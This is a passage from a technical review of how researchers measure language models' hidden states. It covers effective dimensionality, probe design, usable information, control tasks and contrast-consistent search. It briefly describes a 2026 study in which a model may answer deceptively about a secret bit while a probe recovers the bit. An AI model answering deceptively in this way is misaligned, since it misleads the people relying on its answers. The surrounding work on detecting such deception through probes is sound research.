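Effective dimensionality also depends on which states the researcher includes. Suppose a model's states for addition prompts and its states for film reviews vary along the same 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Each group has a participation ratio of 100. If the centers of the two groups lie 20 units apart along another direction, pooling equal numbers of both adds an eigenvalue of 100, and the ratio for the combined set falls to 40,000/10,100, or about 4. If the centers coincide but the film-review states vary along 100 other directions,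 pooling raises the ratio to 200.

The choice of positions has a similar effect. Skean and colleagues measure both prompt entropy and dataset entropy. They compute prompt entropy from all the token vectors within one prompt. For dataset entropy, they average each prompt's token vectors into one vector and compare these averages across prompts. A model's token vectors can be widely spread within each prompt while the averages are nearly identical across prompts, or the reverse.

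Layers differ in scale, so concatenating the vectors of several layers lets the layers with the largest values dominate. Vera instead computes a ratio for each layer and averages the ratios, weighting each by its layer's total variance. This avoids mixing directions from different layers, but the average still depends most on the layers with the largest variance.

### The sample-size ceiling

Centered vectors add up to zero, so the last one is the negative sum of the others. A covariance matrix from *N* samples therefore has rank at most *N* − 1, and the participation ratio cannot exceed this number. With 200 prompts, it can be at most 199, even if the states vary in thousands of directions.

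The estimate can be too low even when it is well below the ceiling. Pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 along every coordinate, has a true participation ratio of 4,096. The estimate from 200 samples is easier to work out using the matrix of dot products between every pair of centered vectors. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor that cancels out of the ratio.

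Centering 200 noise vectors leaves the equivalent of *n* = 199 independent ones in *d* = 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of each vector with itself is about *d*, so the eigenvalues add up to about *nd*. The dot product of two different vectors averages zero, with a variance of *d*. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries in the matrix, which is about *nd*² from the diagonal and *n*²*d* from the rest. Therefore

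$$\text{PR} \approx \frac{(nd)^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{nd}{n+d} = \frac{199 \times 4096}{4295} \approx 190$$

For Gaussian data with any true participation ratio *D*, the same calculation gives a measured value of roughly *nD*/(*n* + *D*). With *n* = 200 samples, the measured value is about 18 when *D* is 20, about 100 when *D* is 200, and about 166 when *D* is 1,000. So 200 prompts are enough to distinguish 20 dimensions from 200, but they distinguish 1,000 from 4,096 much less clearly.

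Vera used 200 problems for each combination of model and benchmark, then repeated the estimates on subsets of 25 to 150 problems and found that the main patterns across prompting conditions held. This makes comparisons between conditions more credible, but the absolute values may still be too low, since the bias affects every condition. Comparing values from different studies requires more care because their ceilings can differ. Li and colleagues used 15,000 passages, so their ceiling is the size of the hidden state. Neighbor-based methods have no ceiling at *N* − 1, but they also tend to underestimate high dimensions when there are few samples.

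### Outliers, rescaling and rounding

Some coordinates of a transformer's hidden states have far larger values than the rest. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, except for one whose standard deviation is 100. That coordinate's variance of 10,000 reduces the participation ratio from 4,096 to about 2, although the other 4,095 coordinates vary as before.

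Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings the participation ratio back to 4,096. This step is reversible, so it does not change the information in the vectors. Multiplying every coordinate by the same number, or rotating the whole space, leaves the ratio unchanged. Many models also normalize the hidden state and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor before passing it to the next block, so that block works with vectors whose participation ratio may be quite different from that of the residual stream. A careful study reports the result with and without the outlying coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of such coordinates and reports that its rankings of models did not change.

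Rounding the states can raise or lower the estimate. Fine rounding acts like a small amount of independent noise in every coordinate. For states in 4,096 dimensions that vary equally along ten directions, rounding each coordinate in steps as large as its standard deviation raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 11.7. The effective rank roughly doubles, to 21, because it gives more weight to the thousands of weak directions that the rounding creates.

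Coarse rounding can do the opposite. A 4-bit grid that has a level at zero and covers values from −300 to 300 has steps of about 43. On this grid, the outlying coordinate in the earlier example still varies, but all the others round to zero, and the participation ratio falls to 1. Rounding does remove information in this case. Rounding a model's weights changes the computation that produces the states, so its effect on their dimensionality needs a separate measurement.

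### Do more dimensions mean more information?

A model whose states vary in more dimensions does not necessarily retain more information about a particular target, such as the prompt or the answer. Pure noise has the highest possible participation ratio but carries no information about either.

Low variance does not imply a lack of information either. In the spectrum with variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1, suppose the last coordinate is +1 whenever the model's answer will be right and −1 whenever it will be wrong. A probe could use this coordinate to predict without error whether the answer will be right. Deleting the coordinate would remove that information but only change the participation ratio from 1.06 to 1.04.

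The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If every layer preserves the whole prompt, a layer with a participation ratio of 2 holds as much total information as one with a ratio of 2,000, so differences in dimensionality between layers must reflect how the model arranges the information.

In some networks, dimensionality falls as the states become more practically informative. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained small networks, not language models, on an artificial world with *S* positions in a row. The network received its current position and a move of up to *A* steps, and had to predict where it would end up. Each position had an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input showed which positions were neighbors. When *A* was small, the states in the last hidden layer had no clear order. When *A* was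 large, they lay along a curve that followed the order of the positions, and the participation ratio was much lower. The value of *A* at which this change happened grew in proportion to *S*.

Ratzon and Barak attribute the drop to training, which pushes deep linear networks toward solutions that rely on few directions. When moves are long, the direction that adds the position and the move is far more useful than the others. A network with a lower participation ratio had thus learned the structure of its environment, while one with a higher ratio had come closer to memorizing a table of moves.

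### Information outside the main components

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found information in low-variance directions of real language models' hidden states. They ran 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages through 21 models from five families, and trained probes to identify the language from the hidden states. In each layer, they trained one probe on the full state, one on the principal components that together held 98% of the variance, and one on the remaining components. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

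In the middle layers of several models, the probe on the main components fell to about 0.09, while the probe on the remainder reached at least 0.99 (the main text gives 96 to 99%). This happened in all the Qwen3 models, in SmolLM3, and in the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters. In the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters, the probe on the main components fell only to 0.77. The effect did not appear in any layer of the OPT and XGLM models, where the main components identified the language about as well as the full state and the remainder did poorly.

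The number of components accounts for much of the contrast. At the layers with the strongest effect, two components covered 98% of the variance, in hidden states of 1,024 to 5,120 numbers. (The procedure always kept at least two, so one might have been enough.) In OPT and XGLM, reaching 98% took between 464 and 3,477 components. The experiment shows that an almost perfect signal can lie in directions that together hold less than 2% of the variance. It does not show that information generally avoids directions of high variance, because the probe on the remainder often had thousands of coordinates while the probe on the main components had two. The probe on the full state had an accuracy of at least 0.96 in every layer of every model, so a researcher who kept only the main components and found a probe at chance would have been wrong to conclude that the states lacked information about the language.

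This mistake had affected an existing measure of how far a model's internal states are shared across languages. The measure first reduces the states to their main components, then checks how often a token looks more typical of another language than of its own. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 out of 1, which appeared to show extensive sharing. Holmström and colleagues point out that the two components used no longer contained information about the language, so the measure could hardly distinguish the languages.

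They also tested how well each model could learn a task in English and then perform it in other languages. Qwen3-8B, with two components at its peak layer, averaged 0.67 over five tasks. XGLM-4.5B, with 1,702 components, scored 0.55, and OPT-6.7B, with 3,477, scored 0.41. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models with more dimensions have more useful states. They do not show that having many dimensions is harmful, because OPT's training text was mostly English, which is enough to explain its low score.

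### Dimensionality across layers

Studies of how dimensionality changes across a model's layers seem to contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers, while Chakraborty and colleagues found a low point there.

Cheng and colleagues took 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a general web collection, and recorded the hidden state at the last token in five models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The neighbor-based dimension was on the order of 10 throughout. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Around the peak, probes for grammar and meaning began to work reasonably well, and the states became useful for other tasks, such as judging film reviews. Models whose peak began earlier also tended to predict text better.

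When the researchers shuffled the words before cutting the passages, the dimension stayed low in all layers. This is further evidence against treating dimension as a measure of how much information the hidden states contain. Shuffled text is less predictable, so a passage of the same length contains more bits, and by the theorem the hidden states preserve all of them. But shuffled passages lack the linguistic structure that the middle layers normally extract.

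Cheng and colleagues also found that passages that were nearest neighbors at the peak had usually not been close in the first layer. They infer that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. The theorem rules this out for information in the strict sense, but the result does show that the model has rearranged the states so that passages have different neighbors.

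Chakraborty and colleagues measured eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all eight, the participation ratio and the effective rank were lowest in the middle layers and rose again near the end. Both studies included Mistral 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement.

More likely, the studies measured different properties of different sets of states. Cheng and colleagues compared one state per passage, while Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the states of many tokens from 100 prompts. If a few tokens have very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions will account for most of the variance and move the participation ratio toward 1. The distances between neighboring states among the other tokens would barely change, so an estimate based on those distances could rise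 in the same layers.

Skean and colleagues measured entropy across the tokens of a single prompt and found a similar dip in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next token. The dip was deeper in larger models and deepened during training. It was much weaker in BERT, which can use text on both sides of a word. Prompts with many repeated tokens lowered entropy further in the middle layers, while random tokens raised entropy mainly in the first few layers.

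Skean and colleagues also used the states from each layer as input for 32 tasks, such as classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, often near the middle of the network, where Pythia's entropy is low. They suggest that these layers filter out details while keeping what matters for the tasks. Since the states still determine the prompt, the filtered details must shrink to directions of low variance rather than disappear.

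### Training, reasoning and model profiles

Dimensionality also changes as a model learns. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tracked the effective rank of last-token states through the training of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models. Prediction error fell almost steadily, but the effective rank collapsed during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank as the variance concentrated in fewer directions.

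The researchers linked the last two phases to different abilities. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text, and the resemblance peaked near the end of that phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during the later contraction. If a higher dimension meant more useful information, most of that improvement should have come during the expansion. Other estimates of dimension may not show the contraction. Cheng and colleagues found that the neighbor-based dimension of a Pythia model's states grew in every layer during training.

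After this stage, further training on example answers or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the effective rank. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered it and also made the model's outputs less varied.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) report in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* that effective dimension stays roughly constant as written reasoning gets longer. They gave Qwen3-32B the worked solutions to 4,407 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. At each point in the solution, they counted the principal components needed to cover 80% of the variance across problems. The count was similar for prompts that asked for the answer immediately.

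Nadgir and colleagues computed the components from the log-probabilities of the next token, not from hidden states, so this result describes the model's output distribution. The model was also reading human-written solutions rather than generating its own. A constant count shows that predictions for different problems remain about equally varied at each step, but the states for any one problem may not keep the same information from step to step. Nadgir and colleagues needed the count for a theory in which the error of a choice among *m* options grows as *m*<sup>2/d</sup>, where *d* is the dimension. A constant *d* lets them treat each reasoning step as the same kind of choice.

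Chakraborty and colleagues propose publishing a model's participation ratio and effective rank next to its benchmark scores. They argue that two models with the same score can differ internally. For example, Qwen-3B and Mistral 7B score about the same on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B has a much lower participation ratio.

There is little evidence so far that these profiles predict anything. Across the eight models, the participation ratio and the effective rank correlated negatively with all three benchmarks, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. The researchers then designed a task in which a model continues a sequence of symbols, and models with lower participation ratios did better on it (a correlation of −0.79). But they had designed the task with this measure in mind, and they tested several correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons.

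The participation ratio is also divided by the largest value it could take, which is the hidden-state size if there are enough samples. A raw ratio of 40 becomes 0.04 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 4,000. Larger models usually have larger hidden states and better scores, so some of the negative correlation could come from the division alone.

### Dimensions that can affect later text

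Every estimate based on hidden states counts any direction in which the states vary, even if the rest of the model does not use it. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) avoid this limitation by estimating dimension from the model's predictions over many possible continuations.

They arrange these predictions in an extended logit matrix. Each row stands for a history *h*, meaning the text so far. Each column stands for a future *f*, meaning some text that might follow, together with one token *z* from the vocabulary *V*. The entry is the model's logit for *z* after it has read both texts, shifted so that the logits for each pair of texts average zero:

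$$L_{h,(f,z)} = \log P(z\mid h,f) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z'}\log P(z'\mid h,f)$$

The matrix registers information that the model has not yet expressed, as long as that information would affect its predictions after some future. For example, a model that adds correctly gives the same answer, 798, to the prompts "327+471=" and "328+470=". But if the future is "798. The first number was 32", the model should predict "7" after the first prompt and "8" after the second. If two histories have identical rows in a matrix that covers every possible future, no later text could reveal a difference between them.

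The rank of the matrix is its number of independent rows. If the rank is *r*, then *r* numbers per history are enough to compute every prediction in the matrix.

For a single future, the rank cannot exceed the size of the hidden state, since each row of logits comes from one vector. With many futures the limit is higher, because the model computes a new top-layer vector for every combination of history and future, and nothing in its design forces these vectors to depend linearly on the same few numbers. With 1,000 futures and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the limit would be about four million, or the number of histories if that is smaller. A low rank would therefore be a finding about what the model has learned.

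Golowich and colleagues built such matrices from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future. The singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in the matrix, roughly followed a power law, with the *i*th proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>. The exponent α was slightly above 1/2 for most models and 0.536 for OLMo 7B.

The threshold is 1/2 because the error of a rank-*r* approximation is the sum of the squares of all later singular values, and these squares fall as *i*<sup>−2α</sup>. If α is above 1/2, the sum converges, so a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, whereas if α is below 1/2, the necessary rank keeps growing with the matrix. An untrained OLMo 1B had an α of about 0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training, so the model learns it.

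A fixed rank can still be very large. If the power law for OLMo 7B continued exactly, about the first 8,600 singular values would account for half of the sum of squares, and reaching 90% would take more than ten trillion. The exponent is therefore weak evidence that the dimension is small in practice.

Golowich and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence from an experiment with text generation. They expressed the row of a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then gave OLMo 1B only the unrelated prompts and combined its logits with the same weights to generate a continuation of the target. The continuations were coherent, and over 15 tokens the predictions differed from the model's real ones by a total divergence of 4.95, compared with 17.56 for a baseline with a history of only five tokens. The predictions of an earlier checkpoint,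 from the end of the model's first training stage, differed from the model's real ones by 6.55. A linear summary of a prompt can therefore carry much of the information that determines its continuation.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a model has exactly low rank if and only if a simple kind of recurrent network can reproduce it. This network keeps a short vector and updates it at each token with a linear map that depends on the token. The rank thus indicates how large the vector must be for the network to make the same predictions as the model.

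The extended logit matrix excludes differences between hidden states that can never affect the text, but a low-rank approximation of it can still lose important information. The approximation error is an average over all the chosen futures, so losing a fact that matters after only one future in 10,000 adds almost nothing to it. Principal components can similarly leave out a low-variance direction that contains all the information about the target.

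## Recoverability and the probes that measure it

Recoverability, unlike effective dimensionality, is measured for a specific target. Researchers train a probe to predict the target from the hidden states, and the probe's score on held-out examples is the target's recoverability. This score depends on the researchers' choices of target, predictor and baseline as well as on the states.

### A probe experiment, step by step

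Vera measured recoverability with a fairly standard procedure. The target was whether a model would solve a problem. To label a problem, the researcher runs the model on it and records 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The researcher then decides which hidden states to use. Vera took the vectors from several layers at the last prompt position and joined them end to end, which gave tens of thousands of numbers per problem. Many other studies train a separate probe for each layer.

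Vera split each set of 200 problems into 120 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing. Each problem appeared with three different prompts, and Vera kept all three versions in the same subset.

Each coordinate is then normalized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the few coordinates with very large values would dominate the fit. The mean and standard deviation come from the training problems only, so that the test problems do not influence the probe.

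The probe itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies the normalized vector *x̃* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability. With *y*<sub>i</sub> as the label of problem *i*, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i -\log p(y_i\mid \tilde x_i), \qquad p(1\mid\tilde x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\tilde x+b)}}$$

The first term, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights, which limits how much the probe can memorize. A smaller *C* makes the penalty stronger. Vera trained probes with seven values of *C*, from 0.0001 to 100, and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the validation problems. Picking the best *C* or the best layer on the test problems would inflate the test score.

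The researcher computes the AUROC on the test problems only after that. To get a confidence interval, Vera drew problems from the test set at random with replacement, recomputed the AUROC, and repeated this 1,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It reflects chance variation in which problems landed in the test set, but not in which ones the probe trained on.

### Usable information

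A probe's score is specific to the kind of predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence part of the definition of information. They start from a class 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. A predictor *f* receives a state and returns a probability for each value of the target. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best predictor in the class, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best prediction made without the state:

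$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid S)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[S](Z)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(S\to Z)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid S)$$

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 1 bit without the hidden state. If the best predictor in the class gives its guess a probability of 0.8 each time and is right 80% of the time, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The usable information is the difference, 0.28 bits.

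If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller classes, it can be far lower. Take a state with two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the target be whether they are equal. The state determines the target, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither coordinate alone is related to the target, and a logistic regression on both can do no better than guessing. The usable information is therefore zero for logistic regression, though a small network with one hidden layer can extract the full bit.

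If a later layer multiplies the two coordinates and stores the product, a logistic regression can predict the target perfectly. The usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit although no new information has entered the network, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with an opponent's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text.

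Usable information can therefore distinguish the trained network from the random one in the earlier discussion of "327+471=", which mutual information cannot do.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate if the class is not too complex. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. A larger class can capture more complicated relations but needs more data because it overfits more easily.

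AUROC is a rougher measure of usable information because it depends only on the order of the probe's scores, not on the probabilities it assigns. An overconfident probe can rank examples well and still have a worse log loss than a constant guess.

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to current language models with a very narrow predictor, the logit lens, which runs the model's own unembedding step on the state of an earlier layer. The target was the answer stated in a passage, including when it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In the Llama models, middle layers generally scored higher than the last layer. On one dataset, taking Llama 2 7B's answers from the best layer instead of the last raised the share of exact matches from 54% to 71%. A low score under the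 logit lens is harder to interpret, because a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that the unembedding step cannot decode.

### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how large the class of predictors should be. The dispute began with studies of grammar in older language models, but it applies to every probe result on newer ones.

#### The case for restraint

A powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the model has already computed. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the states of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For comparison, they built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeping that tag the same in every sentence. Because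 these tags are arbitrary, the states cannot reflect them as a grammatical property, so a probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorize the tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
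| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its accuracy provides less evidence about ELMo. They also found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from vectors that make the word itself easier to identify.

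#### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between learning a task and finding information. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the error of any probe *q* has a simple form:

$$H(Z\mid S) = H_q(Z\mid S) - \mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid S))\big]$$

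*H*<sub>q</sub> is the probe's average log loss, and the last term is the divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities *p*. This divergence is never negative, so apart from sampling error, a probe can underestimate the information in a state but cannot overestimate it. The probe with the lowest log loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

They also object to the control task because its ideal solution is a lookup table from words to tags, so selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing which words are nouns is part of knowing a language.

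Their position has the same problem that the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues raises for total information, and they acknowledge it. If every sentence produces a unique set of vectors, as they assume, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but not about the model.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's state determines the word, so in theory it holds at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Each estimate came from the best of 50 trained networks. The researchers attribute the negative results to limited training data and call for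 a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that probes should measure usable information rather than mutual information. They treat the class of predictors as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property. If a linear probe works, the property lies along a direction in the state, so we learn more about the model than that the property is present.

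#### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures a probe's score together with the effort needed to reach it. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and a good probe lets her compress them.

In the online version, Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For *K* possible labels and blocks that end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*<sub>m</sub>, the total is

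$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where θ<sub>i</sub> are the probe's weights after training on the first *t*<sub>i</sub> examples. Consider an invented case with 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 cost 100 bits. In one layer, the probe then needs 0.5 bits per label for the next 300 and 0.2 for the last 600, for a total of 370 bits. In another layer it needs 0.9 bits and then 0.2, for a total of 490. Both probes end up equally good, but the first layer has the shorter code because its probe needs fewer examples to get there.

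The variational version measures the probe's complexity directly, by adding the number of bits needed to describe its weights to the number needed for the labels. A more complicated probe therefore lowers the total only if its better predictions save more bits on the labels than its weights add.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with both codes. On ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, a network with two hidden layers predicted the real tags with 93.7% accuracy and the random ones with 96.3%. The random tags scored higher because they depend only on the word, while real tags also depend on the sentence. Description length favored the real tags, which took 173,000 bits with the online code, compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy favored the random tags in eight, and description length favored them in none. The variational code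 also removed unneeded units from the probes, leaving hidden layers of 33 to 75 units for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

Using description length makes the result less sensitive to the choice of predictor, but Alice and Bob must still agree on a type of probe.

#### Control tasks for language models

Later work questioned what a control task controls for. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent ways to calibrate a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74% accuracy on random tags for a method that queries the model through a prompt. This method had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite ranking. The paper infers that a representation can help with a control task, so a high control score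 need not come from the probe alone. This is plausible because the random tags depend on the word, which the hidden states encode.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a check on probe results. The method needs some adaptation for whole prompts. Random tags test memorization because the same words occur in training and test sentences. If every question occurs only once, a probe trained on random labels learns nothing it can apply to the test questions. The control score then stays near chance, and selectivity shows only how far the real score is above chance.

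The control labels therefore have to follow some feature that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether activation patching will succeed, that is, whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the link between position and success. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected more than position.

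The best probe depends on the claim. To argue that a hidden state lacks information about a target, a researcher needs to try powerful probes with plenty of data. A linear probe that succeeds with few examples is better evidence that the model has computed the target and stored it in an accessible form. Neither kind of probe can show that the model uses the information, because showing that requires an intervention.

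### Three targets called "latent knowledge"

Studies use the phrase "latent knowledge" for targets that have little in common. For the prompt "327+471=", the target can be the correct answer (798), whether the model will answer correctly, or a fact about the input, such as whether the first number is odd.

A probe for the correct answer is informative mainly when the model answers wrongly, as Gemma did on half of Sun and colleagues' addition problems.

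Vera's "latent knowledge recoverability" refers to whether the model will succeed. A state can predict this without containing the answer, just as a student can know that a question is too hard. Conversely, a linear probe may fail to predict success even when the state contains the answer. On a yes-or-no question, the model succeeds if its answer matches the true one. A state might have one coordinate for the true answer and another for the model's answer, each readable by a linear probe. Predicting whether the two match is the same problem as the pair of +1 and −1 coordinates above, so a linear probe on these coordinates would perform at chance.

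Facts about the input are the least surprising to find, because the hidden states preserve the prompt, but they can still look like hidden knowledge. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model plays a game involving a secret bit, and a probe recovers the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 even though the model may answer deceptively. The system prompt states the bit, so the paper warns that the probe may be decoding a retained copy of the input rather than anything the model worked out.

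### Reading the difficulty of the question

Another weakness of a probe for future success is that it can make its predictions from the difficulty of the question alone. Much of that difficulty is visible in the prompt, so the predictions need not reflect how the model's computation is going.

Suppose that a model gets 95% of additions right when there is nothing to carry and 55% when there is, and that half of the additions fall in each group. (These figures are invented.) A probe that detects only whether the addition involves carrying gives just two scores. Among the right answers, 63% come from additions without carrying, but among the wrong answers only 10% do. The AUROC is

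$$0.63\times0.90+\tfrac12\,(0.63\times0.10+0.37\times0.90)\approx0.77$$

The probe gives every addition within a group the same score, so its AUROC within either group is 0.5, even though it looks like a useful error detector overall.

Vera's two sanity checks, giving every problem the same score and retraining the probe on shuffled labels, would not show whether the real probe detects difficulty or something deeper. Both checks should produce an AUROC near 0.5 in either case.

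The appropriate control is a classifier trained only on surface features of the prompt, such as its length, the size of the numbers, the number of steps, the topic and the words used. It needs the same data split, tuning procedure and scoring metric as the probe. If it also reaches 0.77 in the example, the probe's 0.77 is no evidence that the hidden state adds information beyond those features.

If the probe scores higher, the researcher can train another on the surface features and the hidden state together to see how much the state adds. It also helps to group questions of similar difficulty and compute the AUROC separately for each group, or to shuffle labels only within each group, as the activation-patching study did with positions.

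If the surface classifier's features miss part of a question's difficulty, these controls will wrongly attribute that part to information in the hidden state. A stronger control might train a different language model to predict success from the prompt. A reader who has the prompt could in principle do the same, so information about general difficulty is not lost to that reader. The more interesting information is what remains about this model's attempt at this particular question.

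### The output baseline

A high AUROC shows that a probe can recover information about a target from the hidden state, but the output may carry the same information. To measure how much is missing from the output, a researcher must predict the same target from the output, on the same test questions, and compare the two scores.

The table below gives invented AUROCs for predicting whether an answer is right. The output here is the next-token distribution, and the last column is for a probe that receives both the hidden state and the output.

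| Situation (invented) | Hidden state | Output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output carries the same signal | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Output has lost the signal | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| State and output carry different signals | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Recoverability is 0.80 in the first two rows, but only the second indicates a substantial loss. In the last row, adding the hidden state to the output raises the AUROC by 0.10, even though the state and output scores are equal, which alone would suggest that nothing was lost.

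Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed conditional probing for situations like the last one. They had a different baseline in mind, namely the word vectors at the bottom of the network, but the method works equally well with an output *O*. One probe receives the baseline and the hidden state joined together. A second receives the baseline and a vector of zeros. The difference between their log losses estimates the usable information that the state adds:

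$$I_{\mathcal V}(S\to Z\mid O)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid O)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid O,S)$$

Hewitt and colleagues found that subtraction and conditional probing can give different results for the same model. By subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and its second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent decline between the layers. The second layer had lost some of the information in the word vectors but kept most of what context added.

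A probe can also score higher on the output than on the hidden state. If a middle layer encodes the target in a complicated form and later layers simplify it, a linear probe may do better on the logits than on that middle layer.

The comparison is fair only if both predictors had the same chance to succeed. A well-tuned probe on the state will appear to reveal a loss of information if it is compared with a single number, such as the probability of the top token. The researcher must also say whether "output" means the token, the distribution or the whole text. A classifier that reads a finished chain of thought can use work the model had not yet done when it computed the pre-collapse state. Its score is therefore relevant to what the reader eventually learns, but not to how early an error could be detected.

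### Searching without labels

Ordinary probes need labels, which are hard to get for questions whose answers nobody knows. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to try to find the correct answer in hidden states using only the logic of true and false statements.

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair. For "Is 327+471 equal to 798?", one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher records the model's hidden state for both versions, then normalizes all the "Yes" states and all the "No" states separately, so that a probe cannot simply detect which word is there. A linear probe assigns the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. Training minimizes

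$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

averaged over all pairs. The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. To answer a question, the researcher averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.

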